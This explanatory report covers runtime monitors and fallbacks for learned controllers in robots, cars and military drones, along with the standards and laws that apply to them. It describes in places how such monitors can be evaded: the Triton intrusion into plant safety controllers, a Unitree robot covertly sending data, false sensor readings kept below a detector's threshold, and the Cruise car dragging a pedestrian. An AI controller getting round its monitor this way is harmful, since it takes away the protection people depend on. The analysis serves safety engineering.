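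Fifteen times as many candidates thus produced only 1.7 times as many missed dangers, far fewer than the formula for independent errors would suggest. The candidates all came from one network and probably resembled each other. But the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75, across 60 tasks and three kinds of checking error, using a rule that weighed safety against progress. With a perfect checker it fell to 4.5%, so the checker's errors eliminated most of the possible gain.

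### Situations that look alike

A monitor can certify a command only if its measurements rule out the situations in which that command would be dangerous. Suppose a robot may be in an open corridor or one metre from a wall, and its learned controller wants to drive at full speed. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor allows this in front of the wall, and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses in the open corridor. Wan and colleagues prove that every possible monitor obeys

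$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where $\delta$ measures how well the observations distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if they produce exactly the same readings and 1 if the readings never overlap.

A monitor that cannot tell two situations apart must either allow unsafe actions in one or block safe actions in the other. With $\delta = 0$, a monitor that allows full speed in front of the wall at most 1% of the time must refuse it in the open corridor at least 99% of the time. A faster computer or a better algorithm cannot change this. Al-Eryani's condition on sparse observability shows when an attacker can create such an ambiguity, while this formula covers any cause, including ordinary noise.

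The companion paper *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, when the measurement noise follows a bell curve, two situations must differ by at least 3.29 standard deviations of the noise to keep both error rates at 5%. For a distance sensor with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, that is 33 centimetres. At this minimum difference, $\delta$ is 0.9, so the three terms add up to exactly 1 and no monitor could do better. Averaging four independent readings halves the required difference.

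Telling two particular situations apart is still not enough to certify a command. Suppose a robot's safety depends on both its forward and sideways positions, but its sensor measures only the forward one. The sensor can distinguish two diagonally separated positions because their forward coordinates differ, but no number of readings can rule out that the robot is too far to one side.

Engineers can often avoid the dilemma. They may be able to show in advance that the machine will never get into the dangerous situation. The monitor can also allow only commands that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly until the sensor readings are clearer. If no such command exists, the fallback has to take over.

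### Triton

The theorem assumes that nobody tampers with the monitor or the fallback. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers formed a safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down in an emergency and is separate from the equipment that runs the plant. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that such controllers often have several main processors and constantly check themselves, so that they fail in a predictable way.

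According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved through the office and control networks until they reached the safety system. They installed the Triton malware, which altered the controllers' software in memory and gave them complete remote control of the system. Bugs in the malware then caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. The investigation of the shutdown revealed the intrusion. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

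The plant's safety system had the same role as the trusted side of a Simplex design, although, unlike a Simplex monitor, it was meant to shut the process down under dangerous conditions rather than approve each command in advance. The case is relevant to a condition that underlies all three premises. Wan and colleagues state that engineers may replace the learned controller freely only as long as the state estimate, the monitor's calculation and the fallback remain untouched.

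A compromised safety system does not cause an accident by itself. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes US analysts who point out that a correctly functioning process will keep working without it. They warn of serious damage if attackers combine malware that disables the safety system with a second program that disrupts the process. On a robot with a learned controller, the attacker might not need the second program, because the network may eventually issue a dangerous command by mistake.

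The shutdown is only weak evidence that self-checking controllers can withstand such an attack, since better-written malware might not have triggered the checks. To keep attackers away from these controllers, the FBI recommends an isolated network for safety systems, a one-way connection for programs that need data from those systems, locked cabinets, and an alarm whenever someone turns a controller's key switch to programming mode. A robot could have a similar switch, so that the safe domain accepts new software only while someone is physically present.

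### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator. The driverless car hit the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped with her underneath. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

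Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact because the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the car hit her. It was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, rather than make an emergency stop and stay there as it would have after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat the position as unsuitable.

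The car stopped when a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels put it into a degraded mode. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Cruise's cars also departed from the textbook Simplex design, because part of the driving software itself chose the response to a collision. The case is still relevant to the third premise, that the fallback works from every state in which the machine may use it. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact but is disastrous when a person is under the car. The case is also relevant to $\Gamma$, because the software had inferred the wrong state.

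Wan and colleagues' advice for situations that look alike would have helped here. If the software cannot tell a side impact from a frontal one, it should choose a response that is acceptable after both. Staying where it was would have been acceptable after both, though it would have blocked a lane. Koopman likewise argues that such a car should not move again until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for a remote operator is justified. Some of this information was available, since a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout.

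Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 16 to 160 million kilometres. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal a flaw that rare. The company recalled the software of 950 cars and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety agency's closing report on the case, notes that Cruise has since stopped operating.

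Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact. Koopman, working from the same analysis, argues that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. If Exponent is right, the first impact resembles the case of the cardboard box thrown in front of the rover.

### Harm within the permitted limits

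Even if all the premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that the machine stays within the safe set its designers specified. A delivery robot can take a parcel to the wrong address without hitting anyone. The robot arm that cut a toy hand in the MuTRAP test could have done so while staying within its speed and distance limits.

A monitor between the learned controller and the motors cannot stop a robot from spying, because spying requires no unusual movement. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that a Unitree G1 sent data about its condition and surroundings to servers in China every 300 seconds, without its users' knowledge or consent. A related analysis, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), found audio and video channels on the robot that could serve for surveillance, but could not confirm that anyone used them that way. Stopping such transmissions would take a second check on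 the network connection. Wan and colleagues' proof covers only one checkpoint, and they say that engineers would have to redo the risk calculation for several.

An attacker can also waste energy within safe limits. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) simulates how false measurements in a water network can raise pumping costs while everything looks physically plausible. In a large city, a lasting 5% increase could cost millions of dollars a year.

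*A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) simulates a vehicle that has to keep watch on battery power. A false reading made the battery look fuller than it was, so the control software switched off less important equipment too late. The voltage never fell below its safe minimum, but the vehicle's watch was shorter. A detector missed overestimates of less than about four percentage points, which shortened the watch by under 2%, but caught much larger ones within tens of seconds. In this case, the attacker could therefore shorten the watch only slightly without being detected.

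Wear builds up in a similar way. A robot arm that starts and stops sharply every two seconds does so 43,200 times a day, and each movement may be within the arm's limits for speed and force. A monitor that checks each command separately will not detect the accumulated wear. Designers can add a running total of wear or energy use to the machine's state and set a limit on it.

The guarantee covers only harms that the monitor can measure and the fallback can prevent. A limit on energy use needs a trustworthy meter, and a rule to protect people's hands needs a trustworthy way to detect them. Nobody can list every harm in advance, so a proof about the safe set never covers everything people mean by safety.

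### Mission-level checks

Designers can have the monitor check whether the machine can complete its mission, as well as whether it moves safely. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on a simulated car that had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They introduced faults into its high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint. Before the car carried out a command, the monitor predicted several steps ahead to check whether the car would stay safe and could still complete the mission. If not, a fallback took over, slowed the car and kept it in its lane.

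They ran 108 simulations with each type of monitor:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Check of the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The driving-safety monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. Checking only the mission's current state revealed many faults but saved no missions, because by then it was often too late to complete them. The car completed 52% of its missions when the monitor predicted one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight.

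In a smaller test of 36 runs, Tsai and Hariri let a trained neural network choose the high-level commands. The network completed 28% of its missions without a monitor and 75% with the predictive monitor, so the method can help learned planners as well as hand-written ones.

The result is an improvement in a simulator, well short of a guarantee. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and in 24 of them the car also failed to drive safely. The third premise was again the weak point. The researchers also chose faults that matched the monitor's checks, and the monitor had a correct description of the mission. If an intruder used a stolen account to change the destination, the monitor would guide the car to the wrong place.

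### Claims, premises and evidence

Each claim in the table needs its own premises and evidence. For instance, a proof about the fallback does not show that the robot keeps its camera images private.

| Claim | Premises it needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller cannot command the motors directly | No route to the motors avoids the monitor, including through updates, shared cables and the hypervisor | A review of every route, and an attack by experts who already control the rich domain |
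| The monitor passes on no unsafe command, however many the learned controller proposes | The whole certified set is safe, and the true state is among those the monitor considers possible | A proof of the monitor's calculation, measured estimation errors over whole runs, and tests with a controller that searches for the monitor's mistakes |
| The machine stays in its safe set | Both claims above, a fallback that works from every certified state, and a monitor that always finishes on time | A proof for a realistic model, takeovers on the real machine from the edge of the recoverable set, and timing tests under hostile load |
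| Engineers can replace the learned controller without a new safety argument | The monitor, the state estimate and the fallback stay the same and do not rely on the controller's output | A comparison of the safe domain before and after the change, and new timing tests if the new network uses more memory or computing power |
| The machine stays safe when an attacker falsifies some sensors | The remaining sensors determine everything that matters for safety | A calculation for the actual sensor layout, and physical attacks on the sensors |
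| The machine completes its mission | A correct description of the mission, early detection of faults, and a fallback that can still save the mission | Completion rates with faults that the monitor's designers did not choose |
| The machine does not spy, waste energy or wear itself out | Separate limits on network traffic, energy use and wear, with measurements the monitor can trust | Records of network traffic, energy use and wear from long periods of operation, including under attack |

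## Where is the separation in use, and what do standards and laws require?

Carmakers and armed forces already use versions of this separation, but they have published little of the evidence needed to support its guarantee. A Mercedes car and two US combat drones are well-documented current examples.

### The Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes CLA saloon has a driver-assistance system called MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes developed with Nvidia. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes along a whole route, including city streets, while the driver watches. It runs two sets of software in parallel. One is an end-to-end neural network that turns camera images directly into a path for the car to follow. The other, which Nvidia calls the classical stack, is made of separate components that engineers can test individually against written requirements.

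In The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, Nvidia's head of automotive, explains that the network proposes a trajectory and the classical stack checks it for every frame, on the car's own computer. This is close to a Simplex monitor. According to TechInformed (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the arrangement differently at a trade show in January. He said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low.

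Both descriptions may be true of the same software, but they support different guarantees. A check on every trajectory can stop a dangerous one regardless of the network's confidence, while a switch based on confidence is unreliable if the network supplies the confidence value, as explained earlier. Neither description covers what the car does after the classical stack rejects a trajectory.

The check also adds delay. Wu says the network takes less than 100 milliseconds to go from image to trajectory, while a classical stack usually takes several hundred. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300. Checking a trajectory may be much quicker than planning one, but Nvidia would have to include the check's actual delay in the car's stopping distance.

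The two stacks also seem to share hardware. Quartz, whose reporter rode in the car, lists 10 cameras, 5 radar sensors, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a single main chip. A fault in that chip or in a shared camera could affect both the proposal and the check at once. Nvidia plans more computing power and more sensors, including lidar, for cars that drive without supervision.

For those cars, Nvidia describes an operating system, Halos Core, with a hypervisor that keeps failures away from the vehicle controls. According to All About Circuits, a related version for robots comes in two forms. One is plain Linux, and the other adds the real-time system QNX and a hypervisor that separates safety functions from AI programs. A robot maker gets this separation only by choosing the second form.

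### What Nvidia and Mercedes have published about performance

The CLA did better than any other car that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-test organisation, tested in 2025. Euro NCAP tested 49 models that year, according to Nvidia. The tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but not how well the neural network drives through a city or how often the classical stack has to override it.

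Nvidia also reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified its cybersecurity process and that TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronics. These assessments are evidence of careful development, but they don't provide a failure rate.

The most useful figure would be how often drivers have to take over. Wu told Quartz that this rate was very close to that of Tesla's supervised system, and Hawkins (2026), in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, reports a similar statement by another Nvidia executive, but neither executive gave numbers. Wu also says Nvidia runs about five million simulated tests a day. To judge safety from these tests, an outsider would need to know how many the software failed and how closely the simulations resemble real streets.

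Test rides provide a little independent evidence. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* describes a ride through the city centre in October 2026 in which nobody had to intervene. But the car made one right turn so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. Either the classical stack rated this trajectory acceptable or it did not predict the conflict.

La Rocco writes that the system had already launched in China and North America, with orders in Germany to open in the first half of 2027. However, *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* (Stevens, 2026) still called it "upcoming" in its title in mid-November, so few customers can have used it for long. The driver also remains responsible for supervising the car. Even a good accident record would reflect the combined performance of the network, the classical stack and the driver, and distinguishing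 their contributions would require a separate record of each intervention.

Hawkins quotes Huang's reason for keeping the classical stack, which is that "we don't know what it can't do". "It" refers to Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of reasoning models for driving. Hawkins notes that other companies also combine neural networks with explicit safety rules, although Tesla relies on networks alone.

### The US Air Force's combat drones

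The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. There are two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that carries out the mission. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies may supply the software, and three of them are competing to become the main supplier by summer 2027.

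In the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, all mission autonomy software must use a common, government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Mission autonomy decides, for example, where the aircraft should go and how it should respond to a threat. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and carries out the manoeuvres. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains that the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating both. In February 2026, General Atomics reported a flight of its prototype with mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace.

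This arrangement resembles a learned controller that sends requests to a trusted flight controller, but the Air Force has not published a list of the checks the flight software makes. The software would provide runtime assurance if it refused commands that would stall the aircraft or fly it into a hill, but not if it carried out any command in the correct format.

The interface has a commercial purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* says the aim is to prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Successful flights with different suppliers' software show that the parts are interchangeable, but not that infected mission software cannot reach the flight controls, which nobody has reported testing.

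The Air Force also chose the three competing suppliers for their ability to meet its schedule and price, and it pays the full licence fee only if the software provides the combat capability its operators want. A well-defined interface helps security because engineers know exactly where to put a check. But if every supplier uses the same government code for the interface, one flaw in that code could affect the whole fleet.

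### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operating record for runtime assurance comes from a system that protects human pilots. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to keep pilots from flying into the ground when they lose their bearings, concentrate on a target or black out in a hard turn.

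The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled until its wings were level and then pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and adds a safety margin. The pilot keeps control until any further delay would make the escape too low. The system then carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers gave avoiding harm and not hindering the pilot higher priority than preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them without good reason.

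This record shows that a late, automatic takeover can work in a fast machine for years. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because an intruder might look for errors in the terrain map, which a blacked-out pilot does not do. The pilot can also override the system. That is sensible for a trained human, but a neural network with the same switch could bypass the monitor.

In DARPA tests in 2023, learned controllers also flew a fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The final fallback was also human, since safety pilots on board could take over at any time. DARPA reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

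### Freedom from interference in ISO 26262

Carmakers show that their electronics are safe mainly by following ISO 26262, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2018. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level, according to how severe, likely and controllable the harm from a malfunction would be. Software with no safety role needs only ordinary quality management.

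The standard lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. One permitted way to divide an ASIL D requirement is for one element to meet all of ASIL D while the other needs only ordinary quality management. This suits a Simplex design well, because the monitor and fallback can meet ASIL D while the neural network needs only quality management.

When software of different grades shares a computer, engineers have to show freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. The standard names three ways software can interfere: through memory, timing and the exchange of information. To claim independence, engineers also have to rule out common causes, which make both elements fail at once.

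A hypervisor covers only part of this:

| What assessors examine | What a hypervisor contributes | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It blocks the rich domain's access to the safe domain's memory | A check that graphics processors and network cards cannot get around the block |
| Timing | It reserves processor cores or time | The monitor's longest running time while other programs overload the shared memory |
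| Exchange of information | It controls which domains can exchange messages | Tests with late, lost, repeated and false messages |
| Common causes | Nothing | An analysis of shared sensors, power supplies, hardware and development tools |
| The safety function itself | Nothing | Proof or tests that the monitor switches in time and the fallback works |

The hypervisor also has to meet the strictest grade required of any software it protects. A certificate for the hypervisor applies only under stated conditions of use, and the carmaker has to show that its configuration meets them.

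Spotorno and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut with neural networks. Some designers divide a large model into smaller ones and freeze their weights after testing, so that retraining one part cannot disturb another. This makes changes easier to trace but does not establish freedom from interference, because the models may still compete for processor time or depend on the same faulty sensor.

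ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so even full compliance would not cover a network that overlooks a pedestrian while running exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and argue that a model is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

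These documents give carmakers a way to organise their evidence, but no general method for verifying a large network. Marco Pavone, who leads Nvidia's autonomous vehicle research, said at the 2025 launch of the company's safety system that end-to-end designs "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers cannot verify the parts one by one and then combine the results, because the network has no parts with separate requirements.

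### Aviation standards

Aviation has a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, which describes how to limit a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify. It was first published in 2017 for drones and extended to other aircraft in 2021. The main parts of the design it describes are a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers develop these parts as rigorously as the possible harm requires, while the complex function can be a neural network backed by less evidence.

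A hypervisor alone cannot satisfy F3269, because it neither recognises a dangerous state nor flies a recovery. A manufacturer that follows the standard still needs approval from the aviation authority, and has to convince it that the monitor's limits are right for the aircraft and that the recovery works in every situation where the switch may trigger it.

Aviation authorities also examine the shared hardware. The European agency EASA in 2022 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024 published matching guidance on processors with several cores. Applicants have to identify every channel through which programs on different cores can slow each other and show that their countermeasures work. Bechtel and Yun measured this kind of slowdown on small computers.

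Aviation standards are less mature for machine learning itself. The usual software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace program code back to written requirements. They can do that for the code that multiplies a network's inputs by its weights, but they can't trace a particular weight's value to a requirement that it be 0.31 and not 0.29.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still working on a joint process for developing and certifying aircraft systems with machine learning. EASA's 2024 guidance covers networks that finish learning before they enter service, so it doesn't cover a design like Neural Simplex, which retrains its network in operation.

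### AI in industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart published joint guidance on AI in operational technology with partners including the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advice to plant operators and has no legal force.

Under the guidance's four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the task, set up rules for governing and testing it, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. The agencies consider language models too unreliable to make safety decisions in a plant. Operators should be able to bypass an AI system or return to conventional control, and they remain responsible for safety.

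The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant's control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection into the network. This works for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance. But a learned controller that operates the pump has to send commands back into the network, so the plant's operator needs a monitor on the route those commands take.

An older, stricter standard, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, covers safety electronics in general and advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. Builders can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the learned controller outside the safety function, because the standard's requirements then apply mainly to the monitor, the fallback and their separation from everything else.

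### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January 2027 in the original text. It covers industrial and delivery robots, but not aircraft or ordinary road vehicles such as the CLA, which have their own laws.

Its rules on corruption apply to machines with or without AI. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine's safety depends on and protect them from accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not, and show which version is installed. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

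A hypervisor can help protect the safety software, but it does not by itself record changes or stop a forged update from arriving through the official channel. The manufacturer must be able to produce a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", the regulation also requires the machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. A monitor outside the learned controller is an obvious way to enforce the movement space. Limiting the task is harder, as the robot arm with the toy knife showed.

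The regulation's strictest rule requires an independent body to assess a system before sale if self-evolving software that uses machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. This rule does not apply if a conventional monitor performs the safety function and the neural network only proposes movements, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to separate the two.

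However, it does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning after sale clearly qualifies, but whether one with fixed weights does is debatable. A cautious manufacturer will settle this with an assessor before choosing an architecture.

### When a security fix reopens a safety approval

Safety engineers prefer to leave approved software alone because their evidence applies to one version, but security engineers want to replace software as soon as somebody finds a flaw in it. A fix for the hypervisor can reopen the safety monitor's approval because it may require new timing measurements.

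Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products, including many robots, to report actively exploited flaws, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to fix flaws without delay. A manufacturer that changes a robot's safety software in a hurry must still meet the Machinery Regulation.

For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to determine, before sending out a software update, whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need the authority to extend the approval first. The United States has no such step, because manufacturers certify their own cars and the road safety agency can order a recall afterwards.

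Nvidia designed the CLA's software for over-the-air updates, and Wu says his team produces about ten versions of the neural network a day during development. No authority could examine each one in full. If the classical stack checks every trajectory independently, Mercedes can replace the network and keep much of the safety argument, though not the timing tests.

Builders can also make the safety-related change smaller by delivering security fixes separately from new functions, which the Cyber Resilience Act requires where technically feasible. A twenty-line fix is easier to review on its own than together with a new user interface and a retrained network.

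A manufacturer can sometimes block an attack without changing the machine, as Unitree did by fixing its cloud service weeks before it released new firmware for the G1. An operator can also disable an unused function or filter messages at the network's edge while engineers test the permanent fix. These measures block only the attack routes they cover, so the machine still needs the permanent fix.

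Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it helps to include planned updates in the original risk assessment and specify which tests each must pass.

Safety and security also conflict over reverting to old software versions. If an update makes a robot unstable, a safety engineer wants to restore the previous version. A security engineer wants to prevent this, because an intruder could reinstall an old version with a known flaw. One compromise is to keep a minimal recovery version that can stop or park the robot but has no network connection, which would make the old flaw much harder to reach.

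Access rules can cause the same conflict. Locking an account after several wrong passwords keeps intruders out, but it could also lock out an operator during an emergency. IEC 62443, the main security standard for industrial control systems, therefore requires that access controls not prevent essential functions. An emergency stop should work without a password, even though this lets anyone within reach halt the machine.
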